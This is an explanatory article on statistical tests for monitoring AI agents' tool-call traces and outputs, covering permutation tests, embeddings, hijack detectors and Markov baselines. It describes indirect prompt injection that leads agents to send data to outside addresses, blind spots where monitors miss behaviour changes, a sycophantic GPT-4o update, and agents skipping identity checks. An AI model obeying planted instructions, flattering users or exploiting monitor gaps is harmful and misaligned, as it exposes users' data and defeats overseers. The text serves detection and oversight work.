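# Distribution-level tests on the action sequences and outputs of AI agents

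## What does a distribution-level test compare?

A distribution-level test statistically compares what an AI agent does now with what it did over a period that represents expected behaviour. It covers the full distribution of that behaviour, including which actions the agent takes, in what order, how many, and what text it finally produces. A simpler way to monitor an agent is to count a few chosen events, such as errors or refusals. The methods for distribution-level tests come from general statistics and from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that searches logs for signs of a break-in.

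### The agent and its record

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks through software. The model picks an action, known as a tool call. The software performs it and returns the result, and the model then picks the next action. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) lists mail clients, payment services, file systems and web browsers as typical tools.

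An AI office assistant might have five tools. *Search* looks for documents, *read* opens one, *write* drafts a text, *check* compares the draft with its sources, and *send* mails it. Someone asks the assistant to send the finance team a summary of last quarter's sales. It searches, reads, writes, checks, sends and stops. That run, from receiving the task to stopping, is a session, and its record is a trace. Abbasi and colleagues write a trace as a sequence of steps, each with the tool's name, the arguments (details the agent supplies, such as the recipient's address) and whatever the tool returned. The trace also includes the texts the agent produced.

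An outsider can hide a line in a document telling an agent to forward the file to some address, and the agent may obey it when a tool returns the document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and an agent that follows the planted instruction is a hijacked agent. As Abbasi and colleagues point out, a hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so the trace is a natural place to look for hijacking.

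A rate is a single number that measures how often a given event occurs. If 4 of the assistant's 200 sessions last week ended in an error, the error rate was 2%. A distribution gives the share of sessions at each value a property can take. For example, the assistant might make four tool calls in 15% of sessions, five in 60%, six in 20%, and more than six in 5%. The order of the calls also has a distribution, over all the sequences the assistant could produce, and so does the text it writes. You can calculate the rate from the distribution, but not the distribution from the rate.

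Nobody has the full distribution of an agent's texts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, note that the language model Llama-3 builds its text from 128,256 different tokens (words or pieces of words) and that users often ask for 250 tokens at a time. The number of possible texts of that length has more than 1,200 digits. Testers can only collect samples, which differ by chance even when nothing has changed, so they need a test to judge whether a difference reflects a real change.

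### Changed, unusual, wrong

An operator who wants to know whether the assistant's behaviour as a whole has changed can compare two sets of sessions, such as those from March and those from April. Gao and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for language models that companies rent out over the internet. Customers cannot see whether a provider runs the original model or a cheaper, compressed version, so the researchers collected texts from 31 commercial services offering Llama models and compared them with texts from the model files that Meta had released. Eleven of the services produced a different distribution of texts. A distribution can differ even if no single text looks odd, and a difference does not by itself mean that the service gives worse answers.

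Testing whether a single session is unusual is a separate task, which compares that session with a baseline, the set of sessions that represents expected behaviour. Suppose the assistant calls *send* forty times in a row in one session, when no baseline session has more than three such calls. That session is clearly unusual, but it would barely affect a comparison between two sets of a thousand sessions each. Conversely, if every session in April has one more *read* than it would have had in March, the two sets differ even though each April session looks ordinary on its own.

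Neither comparison shows whether the behaviour is wrong. The forty messages may be invitations that someone asked the assistant to send. A hijacked session may follow the same sequence as hundreds of others (search, read, write, check, send) and differ only in the recipient. And if the assistant has copied confidential files to a shared folder since its first day, the baseline includes that behaviour, so neither comparison shows a difference.

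The same difficulty arises with human users. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* cites a healthcare security leader whose authorised users may log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A system that treats their return as suspicious will flag people who are doing their jobs. For an agent, the missing information is usually the task. A trace records that the agent opened a file, but judging whether it had a reason to do so requires knowing what it was asked to do.

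### A test on six sessions

Suppose the operator replaces the assistant's language model with a newer version. Three sessions from before the update took 4, 5 and 7 tool calls, and three from after it took 6, 9 and 11. The later sessions look longer, with 26 calls in total against 16, a gap of 10. But session lengths vary anyway, and with only three sessions in each group, the gap could be due to chance.

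The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. If so, the labels "before" and "after" carry no information, and any other split of the six sessions into two groups of three was equally likely. Statisticians call this property exchangeability, and *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) makes it the basis for testing language-model outputs. A permutation test relies on this property. It keeps the six numbers, shuffles the labels, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Six sessions can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, ignoring which group is called "after".

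| Group with the 11-call session | Other group | Totals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 9, 7 | 6, 5, 4 | 27 and 15 | 12 |
| 11, 9, 6 (the real split) | 7, 5, 4 | 26 and 16 | 10 |
| 11, 9, 5 | 7, 6, 4 | 25 and 17 | 8 |
| 11, 9, 4 | 7, 6, 5 | 24 and 18 | 6 |
| 11, 7, 6 | 9, 5, 4 | 24 and 18 | 6 |
| 11, 7, 5 | 9, 6, 4 | 23 and 19 | 4 |
| 11, 7, 4 | 9, 6, 5 | 22 and 20 | 2 |
| 11, 6, 5 | 9, 7, 4 | 22 and 20 | 2 |
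| 11, 5, 4 | 9, 7, 6 | 20 and 22 | 2 |
| 11, 6, 4 | 9, 7, 5 | 21 and 21 | 0 |

Two of the ten splits have a gap of 10 or more, so the p-value is 2/10, or 0.20. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test are true. A probability of 0.20 is not unusually low, so the operator has no good grounds to claim a change.

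The operator fixes a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below it. With three sessions against three, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, so this test could never raise an alarm at a cut-off of 0.05, even if every session after the update made a thousand calls. Four against four gives 35 splits and a smallest p-value of about 0.03, which makes an alarm possible.

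With twenty sessions on each side, there are about 69 billion splits, too many to list, so software tries a random selection of them. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which covers how to detect when a modified model performs worse than the original, uses random shuffles of this kind for scores that are not simply right or wrong. It uses them because they control false alarms at any sample size, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other standard shape.

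The false-positive rate is the share of unchanged or harmless cases that raise an alarm. If the sessions are exchangeable, a cut-off of 0.05 keeps this rate at or below 5%. *Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing* (2025) adds that the actual rate is below the cut-off when ties occur or when no attainable p-value equals the cut-off. The six-session test is an extreme case, with a rate of zero because it never raises an alarm. An operator who runs a larger test every day on an assistant that never changes should expect a false alarm about every 20 days. When single sessions are compared with a baseline, the rate is per session instead of per day. At 2,000 sessions a day, a threshold that 1% of ordinary sessions exceed produces about 20 false alarms a day.

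Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given kind, so a figure for power means little without knowing which change it refers to. Gao and colleagues estimated power by simulation, using pairs of models in which they had compressed one model or added a watermark (a hidden statistical signature) to its text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten texts per prompt, their best test had a median power of 77.4% across these changes. It was much weaker at detecting the lightest compression, which stores each of the model's numbers in 16 bits.

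Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value does not show which assumption failed. If the three sessions after the update were one user's retries of a single hard task, they would be long for a reason unrelated to the new model, and the labels would not be exchangeable. A large p-value does not show that nothing changed, because the test may have had little power. With enough sessions, even a difference too small to matter can give a tiny p-value.

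People with statistical training make these errors too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings in every group. One of the most common is to mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. An operator who makes this mistake reads a p-value of 0.01 as a 99% chance that the assistant has changed. But the calculation assumes that the assistant has not changed, so it cannot give the probability that it has.

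### Text as numbers

The six-session test needed one number per session, which was easy to get by counting tool calls. Emails and summaries are harder to turn into numbers. The usual solution is to use a separate model, called an encoder, to convert each text into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, and texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together. "Sales rose in the third quarter" should be close to "Q3 revenue was up" and far from "Your password has expired". Abbasi and colleagues built one detector that writes out each step of a trace as text, including the tool name, arguments and returned content, and passes it through an encoder. The distance between any two steps can then be calculated from their embeddings. The choice of encoder matters a lot because a test can detect only the differences that the embeddings preserve.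 Two payment requests that differ by one digit in the account number may have almost identical embeddings.

Three families of methods build on these ideas. Markov and n-gram baselines learn which tool calls tend to follow which in past sessions, and give high scores to sequences that were rare in them. Two-sample tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and maximum mean discrepancy, compare two sets of sessions or outputs. Density-based outlier scores measure how far a single session or output is from the bulk of the baseline, usually in embedding space.

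### Do security teams know what normal is?

All three families need a baseline, and many organisations doubt that they have one for their agents. In November 2026 Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, published a survey on the subject. It covered 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. In the company's announcement, carried by NewsBreak as *New Research from Abnormal AI*, 46% described themselves as "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, Help Net Security reports. Roughly half said that they keep behavioural baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

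Abnormal AI has an obvious commercial interest in the result. Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company had announced a product that sets a behavioural baseline for each AI tool and agent and flags departures from it. The answers are also opinions rather than measurements of baselines, and they are not very consistent. About 72% of the same respondents thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as software accounts, than from people. Still, Abnormal AI gains nothing from the two in five who feel well supplied with baselines, so the division of opinion is probably real.

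The complete traces needed for a comparison may be missing too. Salt Security, another vendor, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. Only 12.5% could consistently follow an agent's whole path from instruction to outcome, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*.

Respondents to the Abnormal AI survey most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines. Just over half said they typically need at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly, whether or not an agent caused it. False alarms presumably take less time, since there is nothing to repair. But even at one hour each, the 20 a day in the earlier example would keep two or three people busy full time.

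## What can change while every monitored rate stays the same?

Suppose the operator of the office assistant tracks its error rate, its refusal rate and how often it uses each tool. All of these rates can hold steady while the assistant's behaviour changes a great deal. The change may be in the order of its actions, the shape of a distribution, which tools it uses together, or the content of its tool calls and the text it writes.

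### Four kinds of change

In March, the assistant calls *read*, *check* and *send*, in that order, in all 200 of its sessions. In April, it calls *read*, *send* and *check*. It uses each tool once per session in both months, so no usage rate has changed. But it now runs the check after sending the message, too late to correct a mistake.

Coding agents, which write and test software, can differ in the same way. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* that two agents can run the same number of tests, one before its final edit and the other after it. Only the second has tested the code it delivers. To identify the language model inside a coding agent from its behaviour, the researchers ran 24 models on small programming tasks. In one task, fixing a function that mishandled blank text, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread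 the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 ran the unit tests. Using 272 measurements of such behaviour, the method identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the software that ran the agent. This shows that models differ in procedure. However, some of the measurements record named events, such as whether the agent ran a check after its last edit, so an operator who tracked the right events could have noticed some of the differences without a distribution-level test.

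A change of shape is easiest to see with scores. Suppose a program rates each of the assistant's emails for pushiness from 0 to 1, and the operator counts the emails that score above 0.5. In both March and April, 2% of emails score above 0.5, but the other 98% score 0.1 in March and 0.4 in April. The monitored rate stays at 2%, although almost all the emails are pushier in April. The KS distance, the widest gap between two cumulative distributions, is 0.98 out of a possible 1. For example, 98% of the March emails score 0.2 or lower, and none of the April emails do.

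The average score would also reveal this change. If the pushiest 2% score 0.9 in both months, the average rises from about 0.12 to 0.41. But an average, like a rate, can stay the same while behavior changes. If every session takes five tool calls in March, and in April half take two and half take eight, the average is five in both months.

Two tools can start being used together while the rate of each stays the same. Suppose one tool opens customer records and another sends mail outside the company. In March, 100 of the 200 sessions open customer records, the other 100 send outside mail, and none do both. In April, 100 sessions do both and 100 do neither. The assistant still uses each tool in half of its sessions, but 100 sessions now combine access to private data with a way to send it out. A distribution-level test has to compare combinations of tools to detect this change, because each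 tool's own distribution is the same in both months.

Finally, the assistant can call the same tools in the same order with different content. In March it mails all 200 summaries to the finance team, and in April it mails 30 of them to an outside address. The text it writes can also change, including what it tells people about its own work.

A high success rate is weak evidence about such content. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three language models as customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. They then checked the sessions that the benchmark had counted as successes for violations such as breaking a company rule, misstating a policy or inventing a price. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. The exact range is uncertain because GPT-5 judged the sessions, including its own, and the researchers' manual review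 of 131 cases also found faults in the benchmark. The violations are also not necessarily changes, since a long-standing fault is part of the baseline.

### Naming the change

Once someone has named a change, it is easy to write a rate that would catch it.

| Kind of change | Rate that stays the same | Rate that reveals the change |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Calls to each tool: one per session | Sessions with *send* before *check*: 0% to 100% |
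| Shape | Emails scoring above 0.5: 2% | Emails scoring above 0.25: 2% to 100% |
| Joint use | Sessions using each tool: 50% | Sessions using both tools: 0% to 50% |
| Content | Calls to *send*: one per session | Messages to outside addresses: 0% to 15% |

Any change in a distribution changes the probability of at least one event, so some rate would show it. But it is hard to know which rate to track. An agent with 20 tools has 20 usage rates, 190 pairs of tools that could appear in the same session, and 400 possible transitions, counting a tool followed by itself. Arguments and texts add far more rates to track.

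A distribution-level test compares many of these events together, so nobody has to name the change beforehand. The KS test, for example, covers every possible cut-off on a score, so the operator does not have to guess that 0.25 will matter. Such a broad test has somewhat less power to detect a particular change than a test designed for that change. Someone also still has to choose the data, because a test that receives only the number of calls to each tool cannot detect that *check* and *send* have swapped places.

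There is little direct evidence that distribution-level tests detect changes in real agents that leave a monitored rate the same. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) compared such tests with tests of the pass rate, using real calls to four language models in three kinds of task. The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so tests of it never raised an alarm. Bhardwaj then turned each trace into a short list of measurements and applied Hotelling's T², which compares the averages of several measurements at once. This test raised alarms in 86% of cases, which Bhardwaj reports as its power. But the description of the method names no deliberate change to the agents, so there is no way to tell how many of those alarms were correct.

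A better-documented case involves a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April 2025, began to reverse it three days later, and then started adding sycophancy evaluations to the process.

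A distribution-level test comparing the old and new models' texts would probably have raised an alarm, but it would probably do so for almost any update, since updates are meant to change what the model writes. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model felt "slightly" off, but their concern was easy to overrule because they hadn't identified what was different. The company weighed it against the good results and launched anyway.

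Operators can also name many possible changes in advance, with a language model's help. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that turns an agent's instructions into rules about the order of actions, actions that must or must not occur together, forbidden transitions, and permitted arguments. AgentPex therefore already has rule types for three of the four kinds of change. For one airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about outputs and 36 about workflow. A language model then checks each trace against the rules, for about two cents on average.

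Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces of real model runs on a customer-service benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of the 58 sessions where it achieved a perfect outcome. Many of the violations were minor. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which Claude did 449 times across all its sessions, GPT-4.1 did 29 times and o4-mini never did. But only o4-mini changed customers' accounts without first verifying who they were, which it did seven times. The three models' success rates were between 37% and 42%, because the researchers had selected sessions to give roughly similar rates. An operator who replaced Claude with o4-mini and monitored only this kind of success rate would have little warning of the skipped identity checks.

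AgentPex weakens the case for distribution-level tests where the instructions are thorough, but it extracts only rules that the instructions state explicitly. If they don't tell the assistant to check a summary before sending it, AgentPex has no such rule to apply. A comparison with March's sequences could still reveal the swap.

### The agent that still approves 73%

Two proposals from 2026 start from the idea that outcomes can stay stable while the behaviour behind them changes. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) discusses AI agents in banks. It gives the hypothetical example of an agent that consistently approves 73% of credit applications but has begun to approve them for different reasons, which someone could exploit.

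They use it to criticise tests on outputs, including the KS test. The criticism is correct, but only for tests on outputs alone. If the only output is "approve" or "refuse", the approval rate gives the whole distribution, so no such test can find a change that leaves the rate the same. If the agent now approves different applicants, a joint comparison of applications and decisions could show it. If it approves the same applicants on different grounds, the change appears only in its reasoning.

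Narayanan and Nagaraj choose the reasoning. They propose turning the text that an agent writes before each action into an embedding, then averaging the embeddings from a set of approved sessions. They call this average the Golden Path and require at least 500 reasoning samples for the riskiest agents. In their simulation, the monitor compares it with the average of the latest 100 embeddings, using the cosine distance:

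D = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two averages. D is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. If D exceeds a threshold, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning. If it exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, the system takes the agent out of service.

Because D compares only averages, it can miss a change in how the embeddings are distributed. Suppose every embedding points north during approval. Later, half point 40 degrees east of north and half point 40 degrees west. The average still points north, so D is 0, even though every embedding has changed direction. The written reasoning may also not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, as Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge.

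All the data in their study are simulated. They generated random vectors for 17 agents, without running a language model, and shifted the vectors of seven. The monitor flagged all seven, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, and none of the other ten. This confirms that the formula responds to a large shift in the average, but it provides little evidence about whether real reasoning shifts this way when an agent goes wrong.

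The simulation is more informative about setting the threshold. One common method splits the 500 approved samples into two halves and measures how far apart their averages fall by chance. But the live comparison compares 500 samples with 100, and an average of 100 samples is noisier than an average of 250. With a threshold from the split halves, the monitor flagged unchanged agents in the riskiest group about 90% of the time, when the target was 5%. Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed this by repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the approved set.

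### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) presents the Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures of how closely a system of several agents matches its early behaviour. Three of them concern tools. A chi-squared statistic compares how often the agents use each tool. An edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool calls into another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the distribution of tool-call arguments has moved.

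These three measures complement each other. When *read, check, send* becomes *read, send, check*, the chi-squared statistic is zero because the action counts are the same, but the edit distance is 2. If only the recipients change, the divergence can detect it. Other components cover the meaning and length of outputs, and a few are ordinary rates, such as how often a person has to step in.

The index then loses much of this information by averaging. Rath rescales each measure so that 1 means perfect stability and gives the three tool measures a combined weight of 0.25, so the order of tool calls has a weight of 0.25/3, or about 0.083. The index signals drift when it falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. If every measure starts at 1 and the order score drops to 0, the index is still about 0.92. Even if all three tool measures drop to 0, the index is exactly 0.75,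 which is not below the threshold. An operator who wants to catch a change in order would do better to monitor the order score separately.

Rath's data are also simulated. The methods section describes 847 workflows with synthetic labels for correct answers, but the discussion of limitations confusingly refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, as though Rath had monitored working systems. The simulation also does not test whether the index finds changes that rates miss, because either the task success rate or the rate of human intervention would have revealed the drift. The success rate was 50.6% in the systems that drifted and 87.3% in the stable ones, and people had to intervene about three times as often in the systems that drifted.

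## How are action logs and outputs turned into data that a test can use?

Before a statistical test can use a trace, someone has to convert each session into counts, a sequence or a list of numbers, and no test can recover information that this conversion leaves out.

### One session in five forms

This example returns to the office assistant's sales summary, but the figures are now in two files, so the assistant calls *read* twice. The table shows five records of this session. The last two columns show whether each record would differ if the assistant had sent the summary before checking it, or had sent it to an outside address.

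| Representation | The session | Sent before checking | Sent outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts | search 1, read 2, write 1, check 1, send 1 | Same | Same |
| Tool sequence | search, read, read, write, check, send | Different | Same |
| Action types | look, look, look, make, look, release | Different | Same |
| Tools with arguments | search (Q3 sales), read (north file), read (south file), write (summary), check (summary), send (finance team) | Different | Different |
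| Averaged embeddings | One list of several hundred numbers | Same, if the content of each call is the same | Slightly different |

Tool counts are very easy to compute, require no access to confidential content, and turn every session into a list of the same length. They still provide some information about hijacking. Abbasi and colleagues trained classifiers on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions (unrelated to Rath's *Agent Drift*) in which some agents obey planted instructions. A simple classifier using only tool counts reached an AUROC of 0.777. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

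The tool sequence also captures the order of calls, but using it requires more data. Five tools allow 25 possible transitions and 125 possible runs of three calls, and the baseline needs enough sessions to show which of them are normal. In the same study, tool counts combined with ten general measurements, such as session length, gave an AUROC of 0.879. A neural network given the tool names in order and the same ten measurements reached 0.936. Order probably accounts for some of that gain, although the two classifiers also differ in design.

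Grouping actions into types reduces the amount of data needed. If *search*, *read* and *check* all count as "look", the assistant has three types and only nine transitions. At least one published baseline uses just four types. A new tool can also join an existing type, whereas its name would be missing from the baseline. However, a test can no longer distinguish *search* from *read*, and someone has to assign the types. Abbasi and colleagues did this partly by keyword, labelling a tool "write-like" if its name contained a word such as send, delete or share. They compared the labels with an AI assistant's judgement of which tools change something. The labels were right 96% of the time but covered only 44% of the tools the AI assistant had marked. The gaps had little effect in this case, since better labels changed the AUROC by at most 0.024.

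Arguments show which file the agent read and who received the message. But if the record keeps them in full, nearly every call is unique, and a new recipient looks no more unusual than a new file name. One way to shorten them is to use a hash, a formula that turns any text into a number. Identical arguments get the same number, but arguments that differ by one character get unrelated numbers, so the numbers don't show how similar two arguments are.

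Another way is to record only facts that matter. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a detector that records four such facts as numbers for each call, including whether the arguments contain an email address outside the user's known contacts. In one of the paper's banking sessions, a lookup of loan fees returns a planted instruction to send customer information to an outside address. All four numbers are zero at that point because the agent has done nothing odd. In the next call, the agent adds the address as a beneficiary, and the number for an outside address becomes 1. This works well for recipients, but it needs an accurate contact list, and somebody has to think of each fact beforehand, as with a rate.

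Embeddings avoid that requirement. An encoder can process arguments, tool results or the finished email, even when the text never appeared in the baseline. An operator who embeds only the finished email learns nothing about how the assistant produced it. Embedding every call adds that information, but the encoder then has to process far more text, some of it confidential.

On AgentDrift, a detector using embeddings of every call reached an AUROC of 0.998, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the full text scored 0.999. This suggests that superficial features distinguish the attacked sessions from the benign ones. Abbasi and colleagues found many such features, including the token "2026", which occurs in 74% of the benign training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones because the data generator used different templates for each. Rich representations preserve these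 accidental differences along with the important ones. For an operator, a change of year in the assistant's documents could be enough to shift the distribution.

### How pooling loses information

Sessions vary in length, but most tests need one list of numbers per session. Pooling combines the embeddings of all the calls into one such list. The simplest method takes their mean:

v = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

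Here e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of the n calls. If one embedding moves by some distance, v moves by only 1/n of that distance, so a strange call affects v less in a longer session. Max pooling instead takes the largest value at each position across the embeddings. A single very large value survives however long the session is, but a call that is strange in some other way may not affect the result. Neither method preserves the order of the calls.

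*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested mean pooling on agents' plans. GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into valid plans, such as closing the music app halfway through a request for new songs. The paper then ran three standard outlier detectors on the mean of each plan's step embeddings to find the altered plans. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad cases found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The test set had 1,000 good plans and 836 altered ones, so flagging every plan would have scored about 0.63. The other two detectors scored lower than that, at 0.55 and 0.53.

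Advani attributes the failure to dilution by averaging. A new model that reads the steps in order scored 0.92, but it also receives the task the plan is meant to accomplish. In a separate comparison on validation data, a version trained only to match plans to tasks scored 0.82, and one trained only to reproduce the steps scored 0.75. Including the task may therefore have helped more than avoiding averaging.

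Pinjari and Saint-Germain also take a mean, but they first use a neural network to adjust each call's embedding according to its position and the other calls in the session, so the mean can carry information about order. The network is small, with fewer than two million parameters, but they trained it on 9,081 labelled sessions that included attacks. An operator with only a baseline of normal sessions could not train it in the same way.

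Like the Golden Path comparison, an average over many people or sessions can hide changes. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) divided code reviewers' comments into ten groups, from earliest to latest, and examined their embeddings. The comments' average distance from the centre of the first group barely changed, from 0.677 to 0.686. But when the study sorted the comments into eight clusters, the share in each cluster changed significantly. Individual reviewers also changed more than chance would explain, but in different directions that largely cancelled out. Comparing cluster shares as well as tracking the average embedding takes little extra work and can reveal changes that the average misses.

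### Metadata against content

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared representations with and without content on the same sessions. The 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions came from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark with 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, files and web search. In 82% of the attacks, the attacker changed both the arguments sent to a tool and the results it returned. The remaining attacks changed only one of the two.

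The metadata version recorded each call's tool name, a hash of its arguments and the length of the result. The content version contained separate 384-number embeddings of the arguments and the result. Zavrak cut every text to 512 characters, roughly 80 words, before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder would not receive a planted instruction that appeared only on the second page of a document.

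Zavrak trained classifiers on labelled sessions and tested them on tasks that were absent from training. A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.64 with metadata and 0.89 with content. Zavrak also pooled each session's embeddings by both mean and maximum, giving 1,536 numbers, and passed them to tree ensembles, which are simpler classifiers that combine the predictions of many decision trees. The best of these reached 0.975. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, matched the best neural network at 0.917, so the representation mattered more than the classifier.

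The metadata result depended heavily on how Zavrak divided the sessions. When he split them at random, so that training and test sessions shared tasks, the AUROC for metadata rose from 0.64 to 0.898. The AUROC for content rose less, from 0.891 to 0.992. Shared tasks let a classifier score well without learning much about attacks. For example, if most of the training sessions with a certain combination of tools were attacked, the classifier could give a high score to every session with that combination.

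Abbasi and colleagues, who call Zavrak's detector MCPShield, did not find this inflation in AgentDrift. (*ChainWatch* (2026) uses that name for a different system, which assesses the servers that provide tools.) Tool counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.788 on unseen tasks and 0.777 on the standard split. All tasks within an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools, so the tools used are less informative about the task. The size of the inflation evidently depends on the data, and an AUROC for tool counts is hard to interpret unless the study states whether the test tasks were unseen.

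Content embeddings were much weaker at detecting small substitutions. In one of Zavrak's runs, a neural network caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that changed arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another may change the embedding no more than ordinary variation does. Using the full arguments instead would preserve the new path, but it would also make every legitimate new path look different.

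These classifiers all learned from examples of attacks, whereas a distribution-level test has only the baseline to compare against. An AUROC of 0.975 therefore shows that the embeddings differ between the two groups, but not that such a test would detect the difference. Zavrak's best classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.784 on ATBench, a benchmark with shorter sessions and 2,084 tools.

### Did the classifier recognise the model?

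The benign sessions in RAS-Eval came from eight language models, while every attack targeted only glm-4-flash. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising glm-4-flash instead of the attacks. This is a realistic concern because Wang and colleagues reliably identified the models inside coding agents.

To check whether the metadata revealed which model produced a session, Zavrak trained a classifier on benign sessions alone to identify those from glm-4-flash. Its AUROC was 0.41, below chance, so the metadata apparently did not reveal the model. But the impressive results came from content embeddings, which Zavrak acknowledges may capture the model's style. There were too few benign sessions from glm-4-flash to compare benign and attacked sessions from that model alone, so the embedding results do not control for which model produced a session.

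The classifier caught attacks that changed only the arguments much less often than other types. If it had relied entirely on recognising glm-4-flash, it should have caught all types about equally often, because the same model was the target each time. The difference is some indirect evidence that it also responded to the manipulation, but how much each source contributed to the 0.975 is unknown.

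### Changing the encoder

An operator who stores a baseline as embeddings depends on the encoder that produced them. Another encoder gives the same sentence different numbers, often in a list of a different length. Even when the lengths match, numbers in the same position have no particular relation to each other. If a supplier replaced the encoder without notice, a test could raise an alarm although the assistant's behaviour had not changed.

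The safest remedy is to keep the original texts, pass them all through the new encoder and set the alarm threshold again. This is impossible if the operator has deleted the texts for privacy. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes a method for search databases that needs less computation. It uses a learned formula to convert new embeddings into approximately what the old encoder would have produced. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), *Drift-Adapter* reports 95% to 99% of the search recall of full re-embedding. But small errors don't matter in search as long as the right documents still come up. If the conversion pushes every new embedding slightly in the same direction, a two-sample test may flag the error as a change in the agent.

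Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, tested 33 ways of embedding text with ten outlier detectors on 12 datasets to measure how much the choice of encoder matters for finding unusual texts. No embedding was best on every dataset. For finding spam among text messages, OpenAI's ada-002 encoder had an average AUROC of 0.775 across the detectors, compared with 0.579 for its 3-small encoder. On news articles, 3-small was slightly ahead, at 0.911 compared with 0.887. Many encoders first produce an embedding for each token, and the method of pooling these into one embedding for the whole text also affects the results. One encoder based on the Mistral language model scored 0.837 on spam using only the final token's embedding, but 0.654 using the average over all tokens.

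Differences in tone were particularly hard to detect. When the baseline was positive film reviews from IMDB and the detectors had to pick out negative ones, no embedding averaged more than 0.565. In a smaller comparison by Xiao and Fan, a Mistral model asked to score the same kind of reviews directly reached 0.731, while the best embedding method reached 0.547. Embeddings did better on most other datasets, where the unusual texts usually differed in topic or source. An operator who worries that the assistant's emails are becoming pushier would probably do better to have a language model rate each email for pushiness and then compare the distributions of ratings.

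Word counts sometimes detect drift better than a sophisticated encoder. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) looked for changes in social media posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 US election. Tracking the average of weighted word counts detected drift in 75% of cases, compared with 25% for the average sentence embedding. This is weak evidence for word counts in general, because all the reported rates are multiples of 25%, which suggests a very small number of cases.

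Even with a good encoder, results also depend on the reference texts. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tested ways to detect when an agent departs from its intended persona, using 100 synthetic prompts. Comparing embeddings with a generic list of phrases about deviation gave an AUROC of 0.75, while the system reached 0.92 with reference phrases written for the agent's tasks.

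## How does a Markov or n-gram baseline of tool calls work?

Markov and n-gram baselines use only the names of the tools and the order in which the agent called them. An n-gram baseline lists the runs of n consecutive calls that occurred in past sessions. A Markov baseline estimates how likely each call is to follow the one before it.

### Short sequences of system calls

The approach dates from the 1990s, when security researchers applied it to Unix programs. To open a file or start another program, a Unix program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) proposed that a program's normal runs repeat the same short sequences of system calls, and that a break-in usually produces some new ones.

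Their method records which calls follow which, and how many places later. Suppose the office assistant's baseline is the single session *search, read, write, check, send*, and the method looks at most two calls ahead. It stores seven pairs, including "*write* one place after *read*" and "*check* two places after *read*". If the assistant sends the summary before checking it, four of the new session's seven pairs are missing from the baseline, a mismatch rate of 57%.

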